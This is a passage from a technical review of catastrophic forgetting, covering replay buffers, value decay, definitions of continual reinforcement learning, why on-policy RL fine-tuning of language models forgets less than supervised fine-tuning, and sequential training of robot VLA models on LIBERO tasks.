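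Suppose the robot that forgot dock A now succeeds there 5% of the time and at dock B 95% of the time. Another robot protected its old skill and still reaches dock A 95% of the time, but reaches dock B only 85% of the time. If a share x of future orders are for dock A, the forgetful robot's average success is 0.95 − 0.90x and the protected robot's is 0.85 + 0.10x. The protected robot does better if more than 10% of future orders are for dock A.

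The company may not know this share in advance, or may close the dock only for repairs. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026), which is about AI agents in businesses, suggests that an agent can keep old knowledge dormant instead of using or deleting it. Dormant knowledge doesn't affect current behavior but can be recovered. For the robot, that could mean storing the old policy for dock A and not rehearsing it. The paper notes that this wouldn't satisfy a legal duty to erase the information.

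### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Remedies for forgetting can preserve an obsolete goal. CLEAR's stored rewards and cloning losses would keep steering the agent to dock A after it closed, or to door 3 after the vans moved. EWC would protect the weights that mattered for dock A. A designer who can compute the new reward for each stored step could correct the stored rewards, but that wouldn't correct the cloned behavior or the protected weights.

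*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of outdated rewards directly. Its agents could go to either of two targets, worth 4 and 2. Once the agents had learned this, the researchers lowered the better target's reward to 1 and let the agents train only in a small zone around it. A good agent should now go to the other target from anywhere outside that zone, even though it hasn't been there recently.

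In a simulated robot-arm task, the model-based agent DreamerV2 failed with both large and small replay buffers. With a large buffer, it still predicted a reward of about 2.5 from the changed target, because it was trained on a mix of old and new rewards. With a small buffer, it correctly predicted about 1, but it had forgotten the reward at the other target.

The team's solution, LoFo, deletes old experience only where the agent has new experience. When a new step arrives and the buffer holds enough steps from nearby states, LoFo removes the oldest of those. It learns to judge how close two states are by how few actions separate them. With LoFo, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at the changed target, retained its prediction for the other target and behaved almost optimally. In a separate test with a simpler agent driving a car up a hill, LoFo needed about 30,000 stored steps, while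 ordinary buffers failed even with 4.5 million.

For DreamerV2, LoFo blanks out an outdated reward but can keep the movement recorded with it. This makes sense when only the goal has changed, because the arm still moves as before. The experiments covered only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. If the dynamics changed too, the agent would have to keep relearning which states are close.

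LoFo would not help the delivery robot if it never returned to dock A, because no new experience would replace the old. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, use a method that doesn't require a return visit. During training, it picks states at random and moves their value estimates toward a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + ηb.

With b = 0 and η = 0.01, an estimate that gets no other updates halves after about 69 of these steps. New experience keeps correcting the estimates for states that the agent still visits.

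Störck and colleagues added this to DQN and SAC and tested it in six changing environments, including a moon-landing game where the reward switched between two landing pads. It improved on the unmodified algorithm in all six. PPO, which discards its old data, did best in three of them but failed to learn one of the others.

In the mathematical analysis, the error bound for a state the agent no longer visits is smallest with either no forgetting or complete forgetting. Which of the two is better depends on whether the old estimate or the baseline is further from the truth, and the agent usually can't know that. This is the problem with dock A, whose value the method would erase whether the dock had closed for good or for a week.

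Stored rewards can also go out of date when designers add temporary bonuses to guide learning and then change them. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeping the original bonus preserves a record of what the agent received, while recomputing it makes the data match the current bonus but changes the learning problem each time. The paper found no controlled study of which drawback matters more. On-policy agents don't face this choice because they don't keep the old steps.

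### Whether retention should be an aim

Some researchers question whether continual learning should aim at retention. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. Their definition does not mention old skills.

The formal definition starts with a set of basic behaviors, called the basis, which could be all the policies that a given network can represent. A learning agent switches between these behaviors in response to experience. If it settles on one for good, it has stopped learning. The problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever settles.

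Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world that switches at random between ten versions with different walls and rewards, about once every 1,000 steps. The agent can't see which version it is in. Q-learning with a constant learning rate received more reward than Q-learning whose learning rate gradually fell to zero, because the latter stopped adapting. The agent with the constant rate may well have overwritten what it had learned about each version whenever the world switched, but the definition doesn't penalize this. They leave the connection with catastrophic forgetting to future work.

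Under this definition, whether a problem counts as continual depends on the choice of basis. In the corridor with the hidden goal, an agent that can only choose a fixed direction has to keep switching directions. If the basis includes a policy with memory that tries one end and then the other, the agent can settle on that policy, and the corridor no longer counts as continual. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that computing resources and the agent's design usually narrow the choice of basis.

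Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reject the usual division between training and testing. For a continual learner, they argue, all past experience is training and all future experience is testing. On this view, sending the delivery robot back to dock A for a test is informative only if its future work includes dock A. They also reject the idea that learning should produce a finished policy, since an agent with one would have no reason to keep learning.

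In place of the usual measures, they propose *hindsight rationality*. At each moment, this compares the agent's expected return over the next stretch with what it would have expected from some systematic change to its behavior, such as following one fixed policy. The average gap over T moments is

ρ = (1/T) Σ [expected return with the change − expected return without it].

An agent is hindsight rational if this regret approaches zero for every change in a chosen set. For the delivery robot, each order can count as one moment, and the comparison can be a fixed policy that succeeds at both docks 95% of the time. If 5% of the orders are for dock A, the forgetful robot's average regret is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. If no orders are for dock A, the robot's regret is zero.

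Bowling and Elelimy answer the objection that nobody can observe what the changed behavior would have earned by showing that the agent can estimate it from its own experience if it acts randomly enough. They accept another objection, that the measure can't rank two agents, because each is judged on the situations it got itself into. For example, a robot that damaged the entrance to dock A, and so never received another order for it, would have no regret about dock A afterward. They concede that benchmarks may still have to compare agents by expected return.

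Other work supports the narrower point that some forgetting is useful. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that networks learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, even when the task stayed the same. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on tasks where old clues become misleading and new ones replace them, and agents that could learn what to discard did best. That study concerns an agent's working memory rather than skills stored in its weights, so it doesn't show that losing a skill is harmless.

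The best argument for testing retention anyway is that designers rarely know which tasks will return. Without a test, they discover the loss only when a parcel for dock A fails to arrive. Average reward also gives little weight to rare tasks. If dock A is an emergency entrance that gets one order in 1,000, forgetting how to reach it lowers the robot's average success by only 0.0009. A designer who thinks emergency deliveries matter more than that has to think of them before writing the reward function and give them a larger reward.

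## Why language models forget less under on-policy training than under supervised fine-tuning

On-policy training did not clearly reduce forgetting in small agents that learned from scratch. The evidence is more consistent for language models, which already have many skills before the new training begins. Three research groups found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on a new task left most of those skills intact while supervised fine-tuning badly damaged them, but the groups disagree about why.

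For a language model, the question is the state and the answer is the action. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of answers that people or another model have written. For a question x with the example answer y, the loss is

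L = −ln π(y | x).

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the example answer, even if the model would almost never have given it.

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs in this research use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, describe it, one update goes like this:

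1. The model writes a group of n answers to the same question.
2. A reward function scores each answer, typically with 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. GRPO computes each answer's advantage, A = (r − r̄)/σ, where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It changes the weights to increase the sum of A ln π(y | x) over the group. Many versions also subtract a penalty, β KL(present‖reference), measured on the training questions. The reference is usually the model before this training.

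If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. PPO needs a critic to estimate an answer's expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

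GRPO therefore differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could affect forgetting. The model trains on its own current answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones.

### A comparison at equal performance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on three new tasks: solving math problems, answering chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

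The supervised fine-tuning examples for math and chemistry came from stronger language models, and those for the robot came from another robot model. The only reward in reinforcement learning was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The language models were trained with GRPO, and the robot with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings to compare how much old skill reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could keep at the same level of performance on a new task. Comparing one run of each method could mislead, because a model that has barely learned the new task has had little chance to forget. With reinforcement learning, performance on the old tasks stayed almost flat as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing old skills.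 The difference was largest in math, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on the old tasks.

The team repeated supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started out better on the old benchmarks but faced the same trade-off.

Supervised fine-tuning evidently changed more than how the model formats its answers, though formatting could account for some of the lost benchmark points. Similarity to the original model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

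### What predicted forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. Running many large models to convergence would have taken too much compute, so they built a toy task. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

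The network answered the digit question by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The toy task therefore resembles language, where many answers can be equally good. Supervised fine-tuning trained the network on one arbitrary set of labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer.

The best predictor was KL(base‖trained) on the new task, where "base" is the model before fine-tuning. Results from both methods fell on the same curve, and so did results from two different sets of labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for:

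| Measure of change | R² in the toy task |
| --- | --- |
| KL(base‖trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL(base‖trained) gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

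Surprisingly, a measurement on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. In the earlier junction example, the KL divergence between the same two policies was 0.05 on the new task and 0.51 on the old one, so neither number determines the other. The law has to depend on some regularity in how changes spread through a network, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain the mechanism. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a KL penalty on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

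If the law is right, supervised fine-tuning should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the model close to where it started. The toy task is simple enough to calculate the best such labels. For each image, the team found the fully correct label distribution closest to the base network's own and drew the training labels from it. Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. This is good evidence that the answers a model learns to give matter more than the algorithm used to train it. Oracle labels are harder to calculate for a real language task, because nobody can list all the correct answers.

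### The nearest correct policy

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in two ways, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and gives wrong answers with probability 0.60. Many policies would be fully correct, but they are not equally far from the base model:

| Policy | Common correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answers | KL(trained‖base) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
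| Nearest fully correct policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always the common answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always the rarer answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The fully correct policy nearest the base model keeps the base model's 3:1 ratio between the correct answers. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 2.5, so the divergence from the base model is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92, the minimum for any fully correct policy. If every training label gives the rarer answer, the divergence is ln(1/0.10) ≈ 2.30. The additional 1.39 arises entirely because the labels include only one of the correct answers.

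Sampling from the base model and keeping only the correct answers gives exactly the 3:1 mix. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model. They describe policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 as a cycle in which the model samples answers and is then trained on the correct ones. Under the conditions of their theorem, this cycle converges to whichever correct policy has the smallest KL(trained‖base).

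The theorem therefore uses the same direction of KL as the table, while the empirical law uses the reverse, KL(base‖trained). The law's KL is infinite for all three trained policies in the table because they give no probability to the wrong answers, which the base model gave 60% of the time. A real model would still give them a little probability. If it gave wrong answers 1% of the time, KL(base‖trained) would be 2.09 if the correct answers kept their 3:1 ratio, and 3.25 if the model gave the common correct answer 1% of the time and the rarer one 98%. The same policy is closer in both directions here, and both directions predicted forgetting well in the toy task. The mismatch is a gap in the argument, though probably not a serious one.

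A more practical problem is that the theorem assumes the model fits the correct answers almost perfectly in each cycle. Ordinary training takes small steps, and the more common correct answer gains probability faster because the model samples it more often. Suppose the model had one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of answer and followed the exact policy gradient. By the time it was right 99% of the time, it would give the common correct answer about 95% of the time and the rarer one 4%. Its KL(trained‖base) would be about 1.02. The minimum for that accuracy is 0.86, and a policy whose correct answers were all the rarer one would have 2.23. In this example, reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the base model, but not as close as the theorem suggests.

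Staying close to the original model is useful only if the old behavior is still wanted. Suppose a model is asked where an office is, and it usually gives the old address and occasionally the new one. If the reward function still accepts both, reinforcement learning would leave the model giving the old address most of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the new address would correct this answer, but it would move the model further and probably harm its other skills more. Reinforcement learning would also correct the answer if someone updated the reward function to accept only the new address.

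### On-policy data or negative examples

To find out which feature of GRPO protects old skills, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Method | Source of answers | Trains against wrong answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Current model | Yes |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | Current model | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No |

1–0 REINFORCE trains on the model's own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones. It did about as well as GRPO, and SimPO did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter much more than the use of negative examples.

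The team also tested an earlier suggestion that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. They found that this sparsity came from rounding, which erases many small updates in a low-precision number format. With a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

### Fresh answers in each epoch

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with more models. They used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion weights each. They trained each model on either following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition math and two sets of safety tests.

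The table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the larger model of each family. A negative drop is an improvement. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Model and method | Instructions: gain / drop | Knowledge: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
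| Llama 8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO improved performance on Countdown more than twice as much as supervised fine-tuning did, and it caused no measurable forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following more than GRPO did, but it also caused larger losses on other tasks.

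Chen and colleagues removed parts of GRPO to see whether it would still limit forgetting. Without the KL penalty, the balance of gains and drops was similar except for the Llama models on instructions. They also replaced GRPO's advantage with the plain reward, which gives the REINFORCE rows in the table. Forgetting stayed low, so they conclude that the advantage isn't responsible for limiting it. This is less convincing on instructions, where REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO with both models and learned less.

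Generating new answers at every step takes a lot of compute, so the team also tested how recent the answers needed to be. In one variant, the initial model answered all the questions once and then trained on its correct answers for two epochs (passes through the data). It still forgot a lot. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten epochs. In another variant, the current model wrote new answers at the start of every epoch. It forgot little or nothing and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The team tested this on two Qwen models and two tasks, so the result may not hold everywhere. Where it does, models could get most of the benefit with much less compute.

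The poor result with the initial model's own answers is hard to reconcile with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Those answers are samples from the nearest correct policy, the one with the 3:1 ratio, so perfect training on them should have produced that policy. Instead, on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model ended with a KL(base‖trained) of 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO, and its other skills fell by 34.6 points. The model trained repeatedly on at most five answers to each question, so it may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. Sampling new answers from the current model in each epoch would limit this, because the answers would change as the model does.

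### One bump or two

A common view of KL divergence implies that reinforcement learning should forget more than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(target‖trained), where the target is the ideal policy, not the base model. As in CLEAR's cloning loss, this order penalizes the trained model for giving low probability to anything the target is likely to do. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(trained‖target), which allows such omissions, so one might expect the model to move all its probability to the new task and abandon the old ones.

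Chen and colleagues explored this in a simulation where answers were points on a line. The target distribution had two bell-shaped bumps, a large one near −3 for the old skills and a small one near 3.5 for the new task. They trained a model until its overlap with the new bump had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old bump it had lost.

When the model had only one bump, which started at the old skills, learning the new task meant moving that bump away from them. Supervised training lost 0.64 of the old overlap and reinforcement learning lost 0.70, as the common view predicts. The result reversed when the model had two bumps, one on the old skills and a spare one at 0.5. Reinforcement learning moved the spare bump to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Supervised training stretched the spare bump and also pulled probability away from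 the old one, so it lost 0.12 of the old overlap.

The team argues that a language model is more like the model with two bumps, since it already has many separate abilities. That seems reasonable, but the simulation's result depends largely on starting with a spare bump partway to the target. When the researchers increased the distance that bump had to travel from 3 units to between 4 and 6, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too. On this account, on-policy training protects old skills best when the model can already do something close to the new task.

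### Learning only from questions within reach

Lai and colleagues give a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on seven sets of questions in turn. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy after the last set was on average 10.4 points below each set's best score; with GRPO, it was 2.3 points below. On the first set, which contained science questions, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised fine-tuning and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

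This comparison is less controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was ten times the rate for GRPO, and GRPO learned some tasks much less well. On questions about medical images, GRPO finished with 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for supervised fine-tuning. But the order of the tasks wasn't the only cause of the damage from supervised fine-tuning, because supervised fine-tuning on all seven sets together still lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark from 47.5% to 33.2%. GRPO on the sequence raised that score slightly.

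Lai and colleagues originally attributed the reduced forgetting to negative examples, according to Shenfeld and colleagues. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues attribute it to selective updates instead. GRPO makes no update when all the answers to a question get the same score, so it skips questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward the example answer every time, however far that answer is from what the model can produce.

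The test with 1–0 REINFORCE is evidence against negative examples as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that skipping questions the model always gets wrong reduces forgetting, because that method skips them too. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence against this explanation. Their model that trained on its own initial answers also skipped questions it couldn't answer, and it still forgot a lot. In a further experiment, Lai and colleagues removed the out-of-reach questions before training with GRPO, and forgetting increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Selective updates may help, but they don't seem to be enough to prevent forgetting.

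### Losing probability or shifting an old skill

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) turns the two-bump simulation into a theory that separates two kinds of forgetting. The model can stop giving any probability to the old behavior, or it can still give the old behavior probability while that behavior drifts.

Let b be the share of probability that the model gives to the old bump. If the bumps don't overlap and the model already has their shapes right, the loss for supervised training on new data alone is

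KL(new‖model) = ln [1/(1 − b)].

The loss is 1.39 at b = 0.75 and 0.11 at b = 0.10, and it reaches zero only at b = 0. Training therefore removes the old behavior entirely, even though the model could represent both the old and new behavior perfectly. With replay, where a share λ of the training data is old, the loss is lowest at b = λ.

For reinforcement learning, the theory uses a target that gives the old behavior a share a, and the loss is lowest when b = a. The old bump also hardly drifts if the two bumps are far apart, because the drift shrinks exponentially with their separation. Replay doesn't change the best solution in this case, but it keeps small batches from missing the old behavior by chance.

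The theory's comparison is somewhat uneven because supervised training uses only new data, while the target for reinforcement learning already includes the old behavior. In practice, the KL penalty toward the base model is what adds the old behavior to the target, so the theory does not easily explain why reinforcement learning without that penalty also forgot little. The theory also represents answers without the questions that prompt them, so old and new behavior always compete for the same probability, whereas a real model can give one kind of answer to chemistry questions and another to requests for code.

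### The style of the answers

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits the parity experiment well. The same correct answer can take several forms, such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model which form the teacher prefers, while a reward for correctness is the same for every form. Liang and colleagues show that learning the preference can itself cause wrong answers on an old task, even if every example is correct.

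Suppose a model chooses the answer with the highest score. On an old question where "no" is correct, it scores "no" and "nope" at 1.0 each, and "yes" and "yeah" at 0.5 each. A new teacher always writes "yes" and never "yeah". Learning this could also raise "yes" by 0.8 and lower "yeah" by 0.8 on the old question. The average score of the two positive answers would still be 0.5, but "yes" would score 1.3, so the model would incorrectly answer "yes".

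In the paper's model, the two training methods shift the balance between the meanings in the same direction for any given question, but they affect style differently. If the model starts with no preference among forms, exact policy-gradient training never creates one. The researchers prove that, in that case, supervised fine-tuning causes errors on a task the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning causes none. The model represents each question as a list of numbers, and the proof requires that at least one of these numbers has a nonzero average over the new questions and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other.

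The proof is for a simple linear model that answers with a single token. Even there, supervised fine-tuning removes the errors if the steps are small enough and training lasts long enough. In simulations of eight tasks with only 25 questions each, reinforcement learning also caused some forgetting, though less than supervised fine-tuning. The difference disappeared when the teacher had no preferred style and the updates averaged over very many questions.

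This account is compatible with the KL law. In the worked example, the largest divergence came from labels that always give the rarer of two correct answers, which is an extreme mismatch in style. It would be useful to measure how much a full-size language model still forgets when the example answers match its own style.

### Tests of the KL law in other settings

Other researchers have begun to build on the law. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, assumes it to derive how much extra forgetting a mismatched teacher causes. But tests outside the original experiments have given mixed results.

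Chen and colleagues measured KL(base‖trained) for their two smallest models. GRPO had both the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, as the law predicts. Across all the models, methods and tasks, though, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence sometimes forgot less. Some of the differences are large:

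| Model, method and new task | KL(base‖trained) on the new task | Drop on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, GRPO, Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own initial answers, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, own initial answers, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, answers from the 70B model, general knowledge | 48.4 | 28.9 |

The first two rows show that the same divergence can go with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. Divergences on Countdown were much larger with every method, perhaps because its answers are longer. Pooling the tasks probably makes the law look weaker than it is, since Shenfeld and colleagues fitted it to models trained on the same new task. But the last two rows compare the same model on the same task, and the law gets their order wrong too.

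Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that learned new facts from documents. They fine-tuned two models on either invented news stories or biomedical texts, and measured how divergence on the training documents correlated with forgetting in math and instruction following. For the news stories, the four correlations were between 0.22 and 0.54. For the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55.

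These results are weak evidence against the law. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would need to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, which left less to predict, and none of the runs used reinforcement learning. The study also found that fine-tuning most damaged the skills that had improved most in the last stages of the model's original training, such as math and following instructions. A single divergence measured on the new task can't show which skills are at risk.

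Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model as *RL's Razor*, also on science questions. The model kept more of its old skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though it was further from the base model in KL(base‖trained). They looked instead at attention heads, which move information between tokens, and identified the ones the base model relied on for chemistry questions. The model still used about 68% of them after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

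This result is hard to compare with the original law for two reasons. Reinforcement learning started from the model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it is less surprising that it ended further from the base model. The researchers also measured divergence on the old tasks, while the law uses divergence on the new task. Still, if divergence on the old tasks can rise while performance on them improves, then some changes in a model's answers do no harm. KL divergence can rise because of harmless changes in wording as well as new mistakes, which may be why it predicts forgetting well in some experiments and poorly in others.

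## Robots that learn up to thirty tasks in sequence

Large robot models can also keep their skills under on-policy training, though on-policy data alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action (VLA) models on simulated manipulation tasks one after another, with no replay or other protection against forgetting. A VLA model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs robot arm movements. It typically starts from a model trained on internet images and text, and is then trained on recorded robot demonstrations.

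After five tasks, the models had forgotten almost nothing. They forgot a great deal when the team switched to supervised fine-tuning or updated all the weights, and a much smaller network lost most of its skills.

### Instructions as task labels

Each task consists of an instruction and a reward function that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The policy uses the images and the instruction to choose an action. In one set of tasks, the robot has to put a particular grocery item in a basket. If the butter and the milk are both on the table, only the instruction shows which one to pick up. The two goals therefore have different inputs, which they didn't in the corridor. Unlike OWL, the model doesn't need to infer the task or have a separate head for each goal, because the user names the task. An instruction, unlike a task number, can also describe a task that the robot has never practiced.

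Telling tasks apart doesn't prevent forgetting, because the tasks still share weights. The supervised version of the same model also received the instructions but still forgot most of what it had learned.

### Low-rank adaptation

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W₀. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of that matrix. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

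W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Hu and colleagues set the rank, r, to 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training B and A instead of W₀ means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, one can add BA to W₀, so the model doesn't grow.

The restriction is easiest to see at rank 1. Suppose B is a column with entries 1 and 2, and A is the row (3, 1). For an input (x₁, x₂), LoRA then changes the first output by 3x₁ + x₂ and the second by twice that. For an input such as (1, −3), this combination is zero, so the outputs don't change. With rank 32, the change depends on at most 32 combinations of what may be thousands of inputs. Old skills that don't use those combinations are safe, but nothing in LoRA prevents the change from depending on combinations that old skills do use.

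### Set-up and measures

The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model with 7 billion weights, on three sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In libero-spatial, the robot picks up a black bowl from different places and puts it on a plate. Libero-object contains the grocery tasks, and libero-long-horizon has tasks with several steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it.

From each set, the team used five tasks for training and held out five others. They first gave the model some supervised training on demonstrations so that it would sometimes succeed. It then practiced each training task for 10,240 episodes (5,120 for the long-horizon tasks) using GRPO without a KL penalty. The study reports four measures:

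- average success on the five training tasks at the end of the sequence;
- forgetting, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed, in percentage points;
- forward transfer, the change in success on a task between the start of the sequence and the moment before its own training begins;
- zero-shot success, the final success rate on the held-out tasks.

### Comparison with methods that protect old skills

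The table gives average success at the end, in percent, followed by forgetting. Each result is the mean of three runs.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Long-horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 56.9 / – | 55.6 / – | 83.0 / – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 / 0.3 | 93.2 / 1.0 | 89.8 / −2.4 |
| EWC | 66.1 / 0.7 | 82.6 / 0.1 | 86.6 / 0.8 |
| Expert replay | 80.2 / 0.6 | 88.8 / 4.5 | 88.8 / −0.2 |
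| Dark experience replay | 73.4 / 4.7 | 89.1 / 0.8 | 87.6 / 0.7 |
| Separate LoRA weights for each task | 79.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 88.4 / 0.0 |
| SLCA | 69.9 / −0.6 | 84.1 / −1.6 | 86.9 / −1.3 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 / 2.9 | 76.6 / 0.8 | 86.2 / 1.6 |
| Joint training | 85.8 / – | 95.7 / – | 90.5 / – |

Expert replay adds a loss for imitating stored demonstrations, and dark experience replay trains the model to reproduce its own earlier outputs on stored experience. SLCA uses a lower learning rate for the part of the model that handles images and language than for the part that produces actions. RETAIN keeps only half of the weight change from each task.

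Sequential fine-tuning forgot so little that the other methods had almost no forgetting to prevent, and their constraints mostly slowed learning. EWC finished 15 points below sequential fine-tuning on libero-spatial. Expert replay and separate LoRA weights came much closer, and with only three runs, a difference of a point or so doesn't mean much. The advantage of sequential fine-tuning is that it did at least as well without storing anything. These results don't show how CLEAR would do, because it replays the agent's own experience instead of an expert's.

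Joint training did slightly better than sequential training on all three sets. Hu and colleagues closed the gap on libero-spatial by doubling the number of episodes on the task with the lowest success rate, so learning the tasks in sequence hadn't left the model stuck in a worse solution.

Zero-shot success on the held-out tasks also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1% on libero-spatial, from 19.6% to 25.4% on libero-object and from 83.4% to 86.6% on the long-horizon tasks. On two of the three sets, it ended higher than after joint training. The authors suggest that a changing objective may discourage overfitting, but say they have no definitive explanation.

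### Other cameras, robots, models and orders

The camera, the lighting and the position of the robot's base stay the same throughout the original tasks, which might make retention easier. Hu and colleagues varied each of these from task to task. They also tried two other models on other simulators, and three more orders of the libero-spatial tasks.

| Change | Success at start | After the sequence | After joint training | Forgetting |
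| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position | 56.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 | −0.5 |
| Lighting | 55.7 | 82.4 | 87.0 | 0.2 |
| Position of the robot's base | 57.8 | 81.2 | 86.1 | 0.6 |
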